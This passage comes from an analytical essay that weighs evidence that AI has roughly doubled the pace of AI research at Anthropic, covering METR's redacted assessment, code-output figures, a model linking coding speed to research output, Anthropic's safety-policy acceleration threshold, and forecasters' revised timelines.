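This is a serious alternative, and METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. Index scores can't settle the matter, because a better training method and faster researchers would both make the line steeper. Settling it would require evidence about how Anthropic's researchers made each improvement and how long it would have taken them without AI.

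Readers can't examine that kind of evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the acceleration. In one published interview, a researcher gives their preferred explanation, but it is redacted, and readers can tell only that it is something other than AI. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose which of its conclusions relied on redacted material. It adds that much of this material has several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have ended the disagreement.

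If AI assistance has doubled the pace at Anthropic, it should also have had a large effect at OpenAI, whose models are almost as good. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in another LessWrong thread, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, that OpenAI's published data count against METR's conclusion. OpenAI researchers' use of AI has risen about tenfold since July and code per contributor about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost stopped growing. The supply of compute may limit the number of experiments, and AI could still be helping researchers choose better ones, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

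### Twice as fast in what unit?

The figure of 1.9 is the ratio of two slopes, so it is accurate only if a point gained after October 2025 represents as much progress as a point gained before. Nobody has an independent way to check this. If the later points represented 20% less progress, the same scores would mean that progress was only 1.5 times as fast.

The size of the acceleration also depends on the scale. If 5 points on Anthropic's version correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, as they roughly did on Epoch's index at its launch, time horizons would grow eightfold a year at 15 points a year and 56-fold at 29 points. Progress would be about twice as fast measured by doubling time, which would fall from about four months to two, but the annual growth factor would be seven times as large.

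The pace has risen in either unit, which is hard to reconcile with the sceptics' view that gains are steady and linear. But dprkay suspects that the index may tend to produce straight lines regardless of how the models improve, because people design benchmarks in response to models and train models in response to benchmarks. METR also warns that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade. If research depends mainly on messier work, the index could rise twice as fast without research speeding up much.

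### Eight times the code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day to its shared software as they had between 2021 and 2024, though this doesn't mean they got eight times as much research done.

A researcher might spend four hours a day writing code and four on other work, such as planning experiments and discussing results. If AI made coding eight times as fast but every project still needed the same mix of work, eight hours of work would take four and a half, so the researcher would get about 1.8 times as much done. Even if coding took no time, output would only double.

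In that case, however, the researcher would also produce at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase must mean that researchers now use code in place of some other work, or that much of the additional code is of little use. Thomas Kwa of METR worked out the first possibility in 2026. He assumed that coding used to take half of researchers' time and that they now divide their time in the most productive way. The simplest version of his model is

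research output = √(code × other work).

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or 2.8. The result barely changes with σ, which here measures how easily code can replace other work:

| σ | Increase in coding speed | Time now spent coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8-fold |
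| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9-fold |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, AI must have made coding extremely fast for researchers to produce eight times as much code, which leaves them far more time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller increase in coding speed is enough to produce the same amount. The overall speedup is therefore nearly the same in both cases.

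The quality of the code is a bigger problem. In a METR trial from early 2025, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and research output rises 2.1-fold. One of Kwa's colleagues thinks that the code may be 1.5 times as long as needed and that half of it may be nearly worthless. Useful code would then increase 2.7-fold and research output 1.6-fold. Kwa's own central estimate, after allowing for such problems, is about 2.5.

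Progress then rises by less than researchers' output, partly because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Kwa cites an estimate that the speed of research grows with labour to the power of about 0.55. On that estimate, 2.8 times the labour makes research 1.8 times as fast. Progress also comes from larger training runs as well as better methods. If better methods supply half of it, and training runs grow no faster than before, overall progress becomes 1.4 times as fast. The amount of code could therefore increase eightfold while the pace of progress rises by 40%.

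### How much help would it take to double progress?

Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, does this calculation in reverse. If better methods supply between half and two-thirds of progress, they must arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, research labour must increase 4 to 9 times, which is the square of the speedup in methods.

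Even this may be too low. Faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at double speed. Cotra's rough estimate for today is a tenfold increase, meaning that every researcher thinks, reads and types ten times as fast. That is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain from the company's internal models, close to Cotra's estimate. But people judge their own productivity poorly. In the trial from early 2025, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the wording of its questions.

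How much a gain in labour speeds up overall progress is just as uncertain. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in April 2026, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that. A 12-fold gain falls far short by that estimate, but is about enough if Cotra is right.

### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

A doubling of the pace says little about the returns ratio, which has to be above 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. In the growth model from the previous section, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to

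*L*^λ · *A*^(−β),

where *L* is research labour and *A* is efficiency. Suppose that AI has raised *L* 12-fold, as Anthropic's staff report, and that better methods now arrive 2.5 times as fast. Then λ is about 0.37, because 12^0.37 is 2.5. But the returns ratio is λ/β, and the sudden increase does not reveal β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.3, the ratio is 1.2 and progress can keep accelerating without more compute. If β is 0.5, the ratio is 0.7 and it can't.

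To estimate β, researchers would have to track how the pace of improvement changes as efficiency rises, and how much labour and compute went into the research. A year of data is very little for this, especially if some of the acceleration came from a new training method or a single large model.

METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Some inputs cannot keep growing at their recent rate. According to dprkay, OpenAI's heavier users doubled their daily spending on AI in five weeks last summer, to about $7,500 per researcher. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that price, OpenAI can afford only a few more doublings. Reinforcement learning may also already use too much of the training compute for its share to double again.

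### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had less than doubled its pace. It was less certain in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup of just under 2x. It considered a figure above 2x plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the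 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. It said the decision rested on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because expected acceleration is enough under the policy. The announcement is evidence of what Anthropic expects, but it doesn't confirm METR's measurement.

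### What forecasters make of it

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%. Unless developers deliberately slow down, each of them now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather have only the AI than the best human researchers without AI. Their most optimistic member had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

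Their new date doesn't depend entirely on a feedback loop, because extending the recent pace in a straight line, with no further acceleration, also leads to a superhuman researcher by about the end of 2027. Extending the labour gains reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. But these methods are not independent checks on METR, because most of them rely on the same company's data. If the acceleration is closer to 1.4 than 1.9, or if AI caused much less than 80% of it, the case for 2027 is considerably weaker.

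Forecasters were much more cautious a year earlier. In the pilot survey *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predictions, gave 8%. The pace of progress has not tripled, but if it has already doubled at one leading company, 8% now looks too low.

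Naam thinks recent forecasts err in the other direction because they rely on benchmarks. *AI 2027*, an influential scenario by members of the AI Futures Project, implied that models would by now complete tasks over 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measure in their own work, at 80% reliability. That comparison concerns how much work AI can do unsupervised, but researchers who check everything can still gain a lot from an unreliable assistant. The comparison is a stronger objection to forecasts that AI will replace researchers altogether, since it would then have to notice and correct its own mistakes.
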